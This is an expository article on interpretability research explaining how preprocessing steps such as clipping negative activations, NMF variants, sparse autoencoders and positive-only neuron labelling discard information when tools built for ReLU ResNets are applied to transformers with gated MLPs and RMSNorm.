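# What Preprocessing Discards When Interpretability Tools Move to New Architectures

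## Interpretability tools and the architectures they were built for

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products, and usually passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The unit that computes one of these sums is called a neuron. The sum is its pre-activation, and the output of the nonlinear function is its activation. Interpretability tools turn these numbers, or the weights themselves, into something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a list of the sentences that produce a neuron's largest activations.

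Researchers designed many of these tools for one architecture and later ported them to another. The first attempt often fails because the new network's values have the wrong sign, shape or scale for the tool. The usual remedy is a preprocessing step, meaning any change to activations, weights, tokens or scores that lets the tool run or makes its output comparable. For example, a researcher might set negative values to zero or average over all the words in a sentence. Whether the tool's output still describes the network depends on what information the step discarded and whether the network was using it.

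### An image in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNets, a widely copied family of CNNs. The 34-layer ResNet takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer applies 64 filters and produces a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position, one per channel. Later layers shrink the grid to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side, while the number of channels grows to 512. Global average pooling then replaces each channel's 49 values with their mean, and a last layer turns the 512 means into scores for 1,000 classes.

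A tool can read a feature map at any convolutional layer. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) describes a feature map as a block of numbers with height, width and channels, where each grid position corresponds to a patch of the original image. A large value in the top-left cell therefore corresponds roughly to something in the top left of the image. Heatmap methods depend on this correspondence, including Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's feature maps with their gradients for a chosen class.

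The values in a ResNet's feature maps also share a sign. The network's nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

ReLU sets every negative input to zero and leaves other inputs unchanged. Each block in a ResNet computes ReLU(F(x) + x), where x is the block's input and F stands for two or three convolutional layers. If x is 2 in some channel and F(x) is −3, the sum is −1, and the block outputs 0. Because the ReLU comes after the addition, no block outputs a negative number.

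Some tools require non-negative activations. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a matrix without negative entries as the product of two smaller non-negative matrices. Collins and colleagues call it "naturally applicable" to CNN activations because ReLU leaves nothing below zero. They state this assumption openly, but it is left unstated for many tools because it is always true on a ResNet.

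### The same image in a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built an image classifier from the transformer, an architecture first developed for translating text. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear projection maps each patch to a vector called a token, which has 768 numbers in the base model. The model adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token to mark its place in the sequence. It also puts a class token, which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

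The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each sublayer adds its output to the tokens it received:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is LayerNorm, a rescaling whose formula comes below. The MLP handles every token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. It does so in several parallel heads. Each head computes a table of attention weights,

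A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K are two linear projections of the tokens and d is their width. The softmax makes every row of A non-negative and makes it sum to one. The head's output is AV, with V a third projection, so each token receives a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. After the last layer a classifier reads the final vector of the class token and nothing else.

A tool can now be applied to the patch tokens, the class token, the MLP neurons, or each head's 197 × 197 table of attention weights. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object that the weights leave out the vectors being averaged and every other layer. The table is still tempting to use because the class token's row looks like a map of what the model attended to.

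The Vision Transformer builds in much less spatial structure than a convolutional network. According to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the two-dimensional layout is supplied by hand only when the model cuts the image into patches and when someone adjusts the position embeddings for images of another resolution. The model has to learn all other spatial relations from data. A tool can still arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, but by then attention may have mixed information from anywhere in the image into any of them. The class token has no place on the grid, so a tool that expects a feature map has to drop it, even though it is the only token the classifier uses.

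### A sentence in a language model

A GPT-type language model splits text, such as "The ferry leaves at", into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector. The layers then work much as they do in the vision transformer, except that each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations.

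*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the sublayers have added so far. Each sublayer reads from the stream through one linear projection and writes to it through another. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes the opposite.

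A transformer's residual stream contains both positive and negative values, whatever activation function the model uses. Each sublayer ends by multiplying by a learned matrix with positive and negative entries, and the result is added to the stream with no ReLU afterward. Even if an MLP used ReLU internally, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output weight of −0.8 for some coordinate would add −1.6 there. The same holds for the vision transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that it is unusual not to apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream, since even ResNets, the nearest relative in wide use, apply them to theirs.

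### Neurons below zero

The activation function does matter inside the MLP. Most transformers use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth variants of ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as the input x times Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SiLU, also known as Swish, replaces Φ(x) with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

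| Function | Formula | Lowest output | Output at −1 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | about −0.17, at x ≈ −0.75 | −0.16 | 3.00 |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | about −0.28, at x ≈ −1.28 | −0.27 | 2.86 |

*GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) give the locations of the two minima. As the input falls below zero, both functions go negative and then rise back toward zero, so a slightly negative activation can come from either a mildly negative pre-activation or a very negative one.

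A floor of −0.28 makes it tempting to treat such neurons as ReLU neurons with a rounding error. For most recent language models that is badly wrong, because their MLPs have a gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the ordinary form with the gated one:

ordinary: MLP(x) = GELU(xW₁)W₂

gated: MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each gated neuron computes two numbers from its input, passes one (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other, which has no activation function applied to it. If the gate input is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. If the second number is −4, the neuron's activation is about −11.4. A nearly closed gate can also produce a positive activation. A gate input of −1.28 gives −0.28, and multiplying that by −4 gives about 1.1. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in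 Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that one neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. All twelve models they studied have gates, with SiLU in the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models and GELU in Gemma.

Nobody made this change with interpretability in mind. In Shazeer's longest training runs, replacing ReLU with GELU barely changed the held-out log-perplexity (1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU), while the gated version with SiLU lowered it to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

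### What normalization hides from a layer

Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which works on one token's vector at a time. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's n entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain g and bias b to each entry:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ·(xᵢ − μ)/√((1/n)Σⱼ(xⱼ − μ)²) + bᵢ

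Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction contributed little and dropped it:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ·xᵢ/√((1/n)Σⱼxⱼ²)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reported similar accuracy to LayerNorm at higher speed, and many language models now use RMSNorm. The two layers agree when the mean of the input is zero but can differ a good deal otherwise. With every gain at one and every bias at zero, LayerNorm turns the vector (4, 2, 0, 6) into about (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34), making two entries negative. RMSNorm returns about (1.07, 0.53, 0, 1.60) and keeps the signs. Adding 10 to every entry leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, but RMSNorm's becomes about (1.06, 0.91, 0.76, 1.21), which loses most of the contrast between the entries. The mean of the residual stream is therefore available to a layer behind RMSNorm but not to one behind LayerNorm.

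### Three kinds of preprocessing step

Some preprocessing steps are exact changes of coordinates. They change the numbers and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, so the model behaves as before and anyone can undo the step. The standard example, from Elhage and colleagues, is to rotate the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *AdaLog* (2024) provides another example, from model compression. Its compression method cannot handle negative inputs, so it adds 0.17 to every GELU output and subtracts the resulting surplus from the next layer's bias. If an activation of −0.17 is multiplied by a weight of 2, the original product is −0.34. After the shift, the product is 0 and the new bias supplies the −0.34.

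Whether a change to the weights leaves a model's output exactly the same depends on the architecture. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the output. With GELU it does, because GELU(2) is about 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that no rescaling of GELU's input, other than multiplication by one, can be undone by rescaling its output. For gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both a neuron's ungated input weights and its output weights leaves its behaviour intact. Its activation still changes sign, so whether a strong activation is positive or negative is partly an accident of training.

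An exact change can still alter a tool's results. If 0.17 is added to every activation, an inactive neuron's value is no longer zero, and NMF would probably have to fit a constant background. In theory, single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some do in practice and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a common training algorithm. Rotating the residual stream will therefore also change the results of a tool that inspects coordinates one by one.

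Other steps do destroy information, but only information the model doesn't use. Subtracting the mean from each residual-stream vector is harmless in a transformer with LayerNorm before every sublayer and before the output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives general conditions under which the subtraction can move into earlier linear layers without changing any prediction. Changing the vector's length is safe only after the last sublayer. If a vector is halved in the middle of the network, the next sublayer still receives the same input, because LayerNorm divides by the scale, but that sublayer's output then counts for twice as much relative to the vector it is added to.

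The damaging steps remove information the model uses. Subtracting the mean in a model with RMSNorm, for example, would change the input to every later layer. Clipping negative values with max(0, x) does nothing on a ResNet's feature map, where the values are already non-negative, so the tool's developer may never have noticed the step. On a residual stream, it sets every negative coordinate to zero. Even the shallow negative side of SiLU and GELU can matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) zeroed negative pre-activations in about 1% of neurons, and grammatical accuracy dropped sharply.

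This kind of loss usually produces no visible error. Some adapted tools do fail in obvious ways. Chefer and colleagues describe methods that pass a fixed amount of relevance backward through the network and divide it among the inputs of each layer. Where a skip connection adds a large positive number to a large negative one, the shares can become enormous. One unit of relevance might split into 22,026 and −22,025, and the resulting heatmap would be clearly wrong. With clipping, however, the matrix meets NMF's only requirement, non-negativity, so the factorization converges and the heatmaps look normal. They may well highlight recognizable objects, since the half of the data that remains is unaltered, and there is rarely a correct heatmap to compare them with.

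Engineers who compress models discard information in similar ways, but they can measure the effect on accuracy. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes converting GELU outputs in BERT, a language model, to 8-bit integers. If the integers cover the range −50 to 50, each step is about 0.39, and every negative output rounds to zero. A range of −10 to 10 keeps two negative levels, and it beat the best earlier setting by 0.46 points of F1, an accuracy measure. Smaller steps also represent small positive values better, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the negative values. But the loss was detectable only because someone ran the altered model and measured its accuracy.

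### Failed methods and failed conclusions

A method fails when its output no longer measures what it measured on the original architecture. A conclusion fails when the claim about the network is false or the evidence no longer supports it. Either can fail without the other. For example, a heatmap method may fail on transformers even though something it revealed in the original architecture, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph, is also true of transformers and shows up in other experiments. Researchers can also misinterpret a sound measurement.

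*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) documents a sound measurement that was misinterpreted. In 2025, Patrawala and colleagues found that what one layer of a language model adds to the residual stream partly cancels what the previous layer added. The cosine between the two contributions (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but said they had not tested this.

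Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the cancellation between layers by replacing a layer's write with a random direction of the same length and rerunning the next layer. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer's opposition to a random direction accounted for 55% to 70% of the effect. Opposition to anything resembling the previous layer's usual output explained most of the rest, leaving between −2% and 12% for the content of the particular write. Closed gates produce most of this opposition. When a neuron's gate input falls below zero, SiLU or GELU returns a small negative number where ReLU would return zero. That number multiplies whatever the neuron's ungated weights detect, so if the output weights point in roughly the same direction as the ungated ones, the neuron subtracts a little of what it read. Setting those closed-gate values to zero in a single MLP moved cosines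 of −0.18 and −0.22 to −0.03 and +0.03.

The cancellation is real, but most of it does not depend on content. The correction also depends on preprocessing. Dam and Gopalakrishnan computed the percentages after dropping the first token, zeroing the five largest dimensions of the residual stream and subtracting each layer's mean write. When they repeated the comparison on the raw activations, the random-direction share stayed close to its earlier value in five of the six models, but the full split changed in three, according to a rule they had fixed in advance.

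## Clipping negative values to extract concepts

Concept extraction identifies patterns that recur in a network's activations across many inputs, such as one that appears whenever a photograph contains a wheel. Several of the best-known methods for image classifiers use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which requires input without negative values. This works on a ResNet because its activations are non-negative after a ReLU, but transformer activations can be negative, so researchers must alter either the activations or the factorization.

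### How NMF finds concepts

The method starts from a matrix A. Each row holds a layer's activations for one piece of an image, and each column belongs to one channel. NMF searches for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

minimize ‖A − UW‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The researcher chooses the number of concepts, k. W has k rows, and each row is a concept, a pattern of activity over the channels. Each row of U lists how much of each concept one image piece contains. Suppose a layer has three channels and three image pieces give the rows (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (4, 3, 2). The concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) reproduce all three exactly, with coefficients (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). To name a concept, the researcher looks at the image pieces with the largest coefficients for it.

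For a new image, the researcher keeps W fixed and solves only for the coefficients, which again can't be negative. This smaller problem is called non-negative least squares. A new piece with activations (2, 5, 1) would get the coefficients (1, 5).

Collins and colleagues introduced this use of NMF in Deep Feature Factorization in 2018. They gave every grid position of every image its own row, so each column of U can be reshaped into one heatmap per image. On photographs of a gymnast, a single concept covered most of her body. Using two concepts separated her midsection from her limbs, a third separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth isolated the beam. They preferred NMF to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing a matrix, because PCA's components contain both positive and negative values and partly cancel when combined. A component that mostly cancels another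 is hard to interpret alone. NMF avoids this problem because its concepts can only add.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) builds a fuller explanation method around the same factorization. The method takes images that the model assigns to one class, cuts them into crops, and enlarges each crop to the model's input size. In a CNN it averages each channel over the grid, so each row of A describes one crop. After the factorization, it estimates how strongly each concept affects the class score and draws a heatmap for each concept. If a concept makes no sense to the researcher, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorize their activations at an earlier layer. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

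Fel and colleagues explicitly assume that activations are non-negative, and say that any architecture with ReLU meets this condition. That claim is too broad, because the condition depends on whether the particular layer being analyzed ends in a ReLU. A transformer with ReLU inside its MLPs still has a residual stream with values of both signs.

### What clipping removes

Suppose a transformer layer outputs (2, −3) for one crop and (2, −1) for another. Clipping with max(0, x) turns both into (2, 0), which erases the difference between the crops. It also removes about 69% of the first vector's squared length and 20% of the second's. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two coordinates would compute −1 for the first crop and 1 for the second from the original vectors, but 2 for both from the clipped ones.

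NMF's error measure doesn't capture the loss, because it compares UW with the clipped matrix. The two clipped rows are identical, so the single concept (1, 0) reproduces them with zero error, whereas reproducing the original rows takes two concepts. Clipping can therefore make a factorization look better than it would on the original data.

Using signed data directly in the same objective wouldn't help much either, because the product of two non-negative matrices has no negative entries. The closest it can get to −3 is 0. The loss would be visible, though, as a squared error of at least 9 + 1 = 10.

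How much clipping removes depends on how the values are distributed. If a coordinate's values are symmetric around zero, clipping removes half of their mean square. If negative values are rare and small, clipping removes very little, though the lost part could still affect the model's computation.

Adding a constant preserves more information than clipping. Adding 3 to every entry turns the two crops into (5, 0) and (5, 2), which are still 2 apart, and subtracting 3 recovers the original values. But zero no longer means "absent", and some concept has to fit the added constant. The most negative value, −3, becomes 0, which NMF treats as nothing to explain, even though −3 had the largest magnitude of any entry in either vector. The constant also depends on the lowest value in the data, so a single outlier at −40 would require adding 40 to every entry.

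A researcher could instead give each coordinate two columns, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. The crops would become (2, 0, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 0, 1). This discards nothing, but it doubles the width of the matrix, and NMF may produce concepts that contain both the positive and negative parts of the same coordinate.

### Factorizations that accept negative values

Semi-NMF avoids the problem by keeping the coefficients in U non-negative but allowing W to have entries of either sign. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares the concepts of different image classifiers. It uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers, with ten concepts for each class.

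On the two example crops, semi-NMF can return the concepts (1, 0) and (0, −1), with coefficients (2, 3) for the first crop and (2, 1) for the second, which is as readable as anything from ordinary NMF. It can also return the concepts (2, −3) and (0, 2). The second crop is then one unit of each, and the second concept cancels part of the first. Both answers fit exactly, and the constraint doesn't favor the readable one. Semi-NMF therefore reintroduces some of the cancellation that Collins and colleagues disliked in PCA, though it still guarantees that no image contains a negative amount of a concept.

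Using a different factorization for each architecture also makes the architectures harder to compare. Kondapaneni and colleagues noticed that ResNets had a longer tail of concepts that were both unimportant and hard to predict from the other model. This could be a fact about ResNets, or it could come from the stricter factorization or from the use of average pooling for ResNets and the class token for vision transformers. The reconstruction errors don't settle the question, because they aren't adjusted for the size of each model's activations and don't differ consistently by architecture. The error was 205.5 for a ResNet-50, 926.9 for a small vision transformer, and 191.0 for another vision transformer, trained with the self-supervised method DINO. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction error may explain some of their similarity results.

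Convex NMF is stricter than semi-NMF. The coefficients are still non-negative, and every concept must be a weighted average of actual data points:

A ≈ UW, with W = GA

Here each row of G contains non-negative weights that add up to one. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for video transformers. It groups each video's features into connected regions of space and time, averages the features within each region, and then factorizes the averages from 30 videos.

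With the two example crops, convex NMF can return the crops themselves or any mixture of them, such as (2, −2). It can't return (0, −1), because every mixture has a 2 in the first position. This restriction lets a researcher trace a concept back to the examples that went into it, but the method can't separate two patterns that always occur together. Its concepts also still have both positive and negative entries. Anyone who reimplements the video method should check the orientation of the matrix, because Kowal and colleagues define it with one region per row, and with that layout their printed formula averages channels instead of regions.

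Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They kept the coefficients non-negative because additive parts tend to be interpretable, but allowed the features to have positive and negative values because neuron activations have both. To test a feature, they had a language model describe it and then write sentences that did or didn't fit the description. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. Semi-NMF also outperformed publicly available sparse autoencoders at steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations to change the text it writes. But they had to test each feature in both directions, because a non-negative coefficient shows only that a feature is present, and some features suppress a concept instead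 of promoting it.

### Whether GELU is to blame

Kowal and colleagues factorized the keys of attention heads, which contain negative values because each key is a linear projection of the residual stream, usually after normalization. They attribute the negative values to GELU instead, writing that NMF "cannot be applied to transformers as they use GeLU non-linearities". GELU does produce negative values, but it isn't applied between the projection and the values the tool reads, so the keys would contain negative numbers even if every MLP in the model used ReLU.

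The explanation fits some layers much better than others:

| Layer that the tool reads | Lowest possible value | Source of negative values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet block output | 0 | none |
| Neuron in an ungated GELU MLP, as in GPT-2 | about −0.17 | GELU |
| Neuron in a gated MLP, as in Llama or Gemma | no fixed limit | mostly the ungated projection |
| Attention key | no fixed limit | linear projection |
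| Transformer block output | no fixed limit | sums of linear projections |

The wrong explanation did no harm in the video study, because convex NMF accepts negative values from any source. But it could mislead someone who uses it to justify clipping. If GELU were the only cause, clipping would change each entry by at most 0.17. Keys and block outputs have no such limit, and their negative entries may be as large as their positive ones.

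Nobody seems to have measured how much clipping loses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that the preprocessing NMF needs "may distort the activation-space structure" but gives no measurement. Kowal and colleagues and Kondapaneni and colleagues both avoid clipping, and neither group reports how much it would have lost. The survey also describes large-scale comparisons between semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders as limited, so the best replacement for NMF is also an open question.

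Measurements on CNNs show that NMF reconstruction can greatly reduce accuracy even without clipping. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with the NMF reconstruction UW, and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40% with CRAFT's factorization. Low reconstruction error was also a poor guide to how well predictions were preserved. On ImageNet, an older NMF method called ICE had a lower error than CRAFT (0.296 against 0.451) but changed the model's output probabilities more (a divergence of 0.359 against 0.240).

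FACE adds a penalty to the NMF objective for changing the model's predictions, and with this penalty the ResNet-34 kept its correct labels in the substitution test. Bhusal and colleagues describe the method as suitable only for CNNs and leave transformers to future work. The same test would work on a transformer with clipped activations if the resulting predictions were compared with those from the original signed values. Until someone runs that test, a concept extracted from a clipped transformer is weak evidence about what the model uses, even if the concept looks sensible.

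### Non-negative codes in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have largely taken over the role of NMF in research on language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a short list of active features. For an activation vector x it computes

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + b′

The code z is a vector with one value per feature, and each column of the dictionary D is the direction one feature adds. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses ReLU for σ, so no feature can have a negative value. Another common choice, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

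Like the coefficients in semi-NMF, these codes must be nonnegative, but this constraint is much less destructive than clipping the data. The SAE receives x with its negative values intact, the columns of D can contain values of either sign, and training penalizes the difference between x̂ and the original x. With one feature for (1, 0) and another for (0, −1), an SAE can represent the example vector (2, −3) with the code (2, 3), and (2, −1) with the code (2, 1). If the SAE lacks a feature for a negative direction, its reconstruction error reflects what it missed.

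*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that clipping negative values wastes features. If a model represents male and female as opposite directions on one axis, a non-negative code needs two features for one variable. AbsTopK instead keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. From (3, −4, 1, 0.5) with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. In the paper's main illustration, one feature is positive on the word "man" and negative on "woman".

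Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found lower reconstruction error with AbsTopK at most levels of sparsity. They also used the features to steer models toward refusing harmful requests. At layer 16 of Gemma2-2B, the score on the safety test HarmBench rose from 19.0 to 71.7 with AbsTopK and to 70.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52.2 to 51.0 with AbsTopK and to 48.5 with TopK. AbsTopK's advantage over TopK was small on HarmBench and more noticeable on MMLU.

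They go further and argue that non-negativity discards half of the representation space. That is a fair claim about a fixed dictionary, but a trained SAE can learn a second feature for the opposite direction, so the constraint mostly reduces its capacity. An AbsTopK dictionary can represent twice as many directions with the same number of parameters, which could explain part of its advantage.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) later found, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, that AbsTopK reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK. Its error was 0.177 against 0.166 on the language model Pythia-160M, and 0.235 against 0.217 on the vision transformer DINOv2. AbsTopK did much better on artificial data, but they had generated those data from signed codes, which a signed SAE is built to represent. They suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement with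 Zhu and colleagues.

AbsTopK did improve stability on Pythia-160M. When Nelson and colleagues trained the same SAE twice, the overlap between the features active on a given input was 0.398 with TopK and 0.631 with AbsTopK. On DINOv2, the overlap barely changed (0.519 against 0.524). Opposite pairs of features may partly explain TopK's lower figure on Pythia, since in dictionary-learning theory near-duplicate directions (including mirrored ones) make a code harder to recover consistently.

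The capacity argument depends on how many features come in opposite pairs. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a fraction p of features are paired, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times the width of a non-negative one. If 10% of features are paired, that saves 5% of the width. They also trained a signed SAE with 16,384 features and a non-negative one with 32,768 at three places in each of two language models. The signed SAE was at least as good across the whole tested range at three of the six places, and close behind at the others. It also had far fewer dead features (ones that never activate).

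But Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides of a signed feature were rarely opposites that anyone could name. This held for every method they tested, in an audit where the judges didn't know which method had produced a feature. A feature with "man" on one side and "woman" on the other is probably not typical. A signed SAE often seems to save space by storing two unrelated patterns, one on each side of zero.

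### Signed codes in transcoders

A transcoder is like an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and see whether the model still works. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports such an experiment on the vision transformers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the paper's cross-layer transcoders, the code from one layer also helps predict the MLP outputs of later layers.

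*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* compares JumpReLU with two versions of TopK, one that keeps only positive values and one that also keeps negative ones. The table below gives the paper's reported classification accuracy, in percent, when transcoders replaced the MLP outputs for patch tokens in all twelve layers. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are both CLIP models, and ViT-B/32 uses larger patches.

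| Dataset and model | Original | JumpReLU | ReLU-Top-k | Abs-Top-k (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.65 | 49.63 | 51.12 | 48.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 65.97 | 62.40 | 58.57 | 56.59 |
| COCO, ViT-B/32 | 43.12 | 39.04 | 38.94 | 39.68 |
| COCO, ViT-B/16 | 43.56 | 42.72 | 42.00 | 35.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/32 | 80.42 | 71.96 | 68.74 | 60.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 | 84.34 | 83.04 | 81.40 | 73.06 |

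The signed code came last in five of the six rows, and on ImageNet-100 it trailed its non-negative counterpart by more than eight points. When transcoders replaced only the last five layers, however, the signed code reached 63.18% on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, against 61.69% for ReLU-Top-k. The original model scored 61.65%, and a perfect copy would match that, so the signed code's higher accuracy isn't clean evidence of a faithful replacement. When the transcoders replaced only the class token, all three codes stayed within about 1.3 points of the original in every setting.

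It is unclear why signed codes do so badly in the early layers. Each transcoder learned from the original model's activations, so in a full replacement, errors from earlier transcoders alter the inputs to later ones, and small differences could grow. All three codes also shared training settings, which may not have suited them equally. Whatever the cause, the experiment gives little support to the idea that allowing negative values makes a code more faithful in general.

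### Why researchers keep codes non-negative

Collins and colleagues made one argument for non-negative codes when they made the case for NMF. When features can only be present or absent, a researcher can read an activation as a list of the features it contains. Features in an SAE can still cancel each other, since their directions have both positive and negative components, but no feature appears in a negative amount. An SAE can use two features to represent two opposite directions. The pair takes up space in the dictionary, but usually at most one of them needs to be active, so the code for any one input doesn't need more active features.

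Zero also has a clearer meaning in a non-negative code, where setting a feature to zero removes it. In a signed code, zero lies between two active states, so setting a man–woman feature to zero moves the activation to a midpoint. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this affected one of their tests, which removes an unwanted association by setting features to zero. TopK scored 0.381 on that test and AbsTopK scored 0.330. Zhu and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking on the same kind of test, so the effect may depend on the model or the training.

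Separate features also let a researcher name each direction on its own, which fits the finding that nameable opposites are rare. For steering, a single signed feature may work better. Wieciech and colleagues found that one signed feature could adjust a model's behaviour in either direction, while a pair of supposedly opposite non-negative features could not.

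## Reading neurons only by their positive activations

Besides extracting concepts spread over many channels, researchers study neurons one at a time and give each a short label, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning". They usually choose the label by reading the texts where the neuron's activation is highest. In a ReLU network, this leaves out only zeros and weaker positive activations. In a gated network, it also leaves out negative activations, which can be just as strong as the positive ones.

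### How a neuron gets its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the procedure at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It works like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest values.
2. Show these excerpts to another language model, the explainer, and ask what makes the neuron respond.
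3. Give the description to a simulator, a language model that predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some new excerpts. The closer the predictions follow the real values, the higher the description's score.

Negative values can drop out at every step. The ranking keeps only the highest activations. The explainer then receives each token with its activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, a format described in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) that can't represent negative numbers. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 6, 0.1, −0.2 and −9. If 6 becomes 10 and anything below zero becomes 0, the explainer receives 10, 0, 0 and 0 after rounding, and the neuron's strongest response looks like no activation. The simulator predicts activations on the same scale, so missing the −9 doesn't lower a description's score.

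Reading only positive activations discarded little in GPT-2 XL, because its ungated GELU neurons barely go below zero. The same rule could discard an activation of −11 from a gated Llama neuron.

The labels had other problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best-scoring 0.6% and found that even those were far from faithful. Some other labelling methods reduce each activation to on or off, which also loses information, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out.

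### Labelling both signs

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, adapted the procedure to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gated model. They collected the most positive and the most negative excerpts separately, and labelled both sides of all 458,752 MLP neurons. One neuron's highest activations come from texts about the eastern Sierra and beer from the East Coast, and its lowest from texts about Portland and Puget Sound. A tool that read only positive activations would have missed the texts about Portland and Puget Sound. The automatic labels scored slightly better than labels written by people, with an average correlation with the real activations of 0.61, against 0.55 for the human labels.

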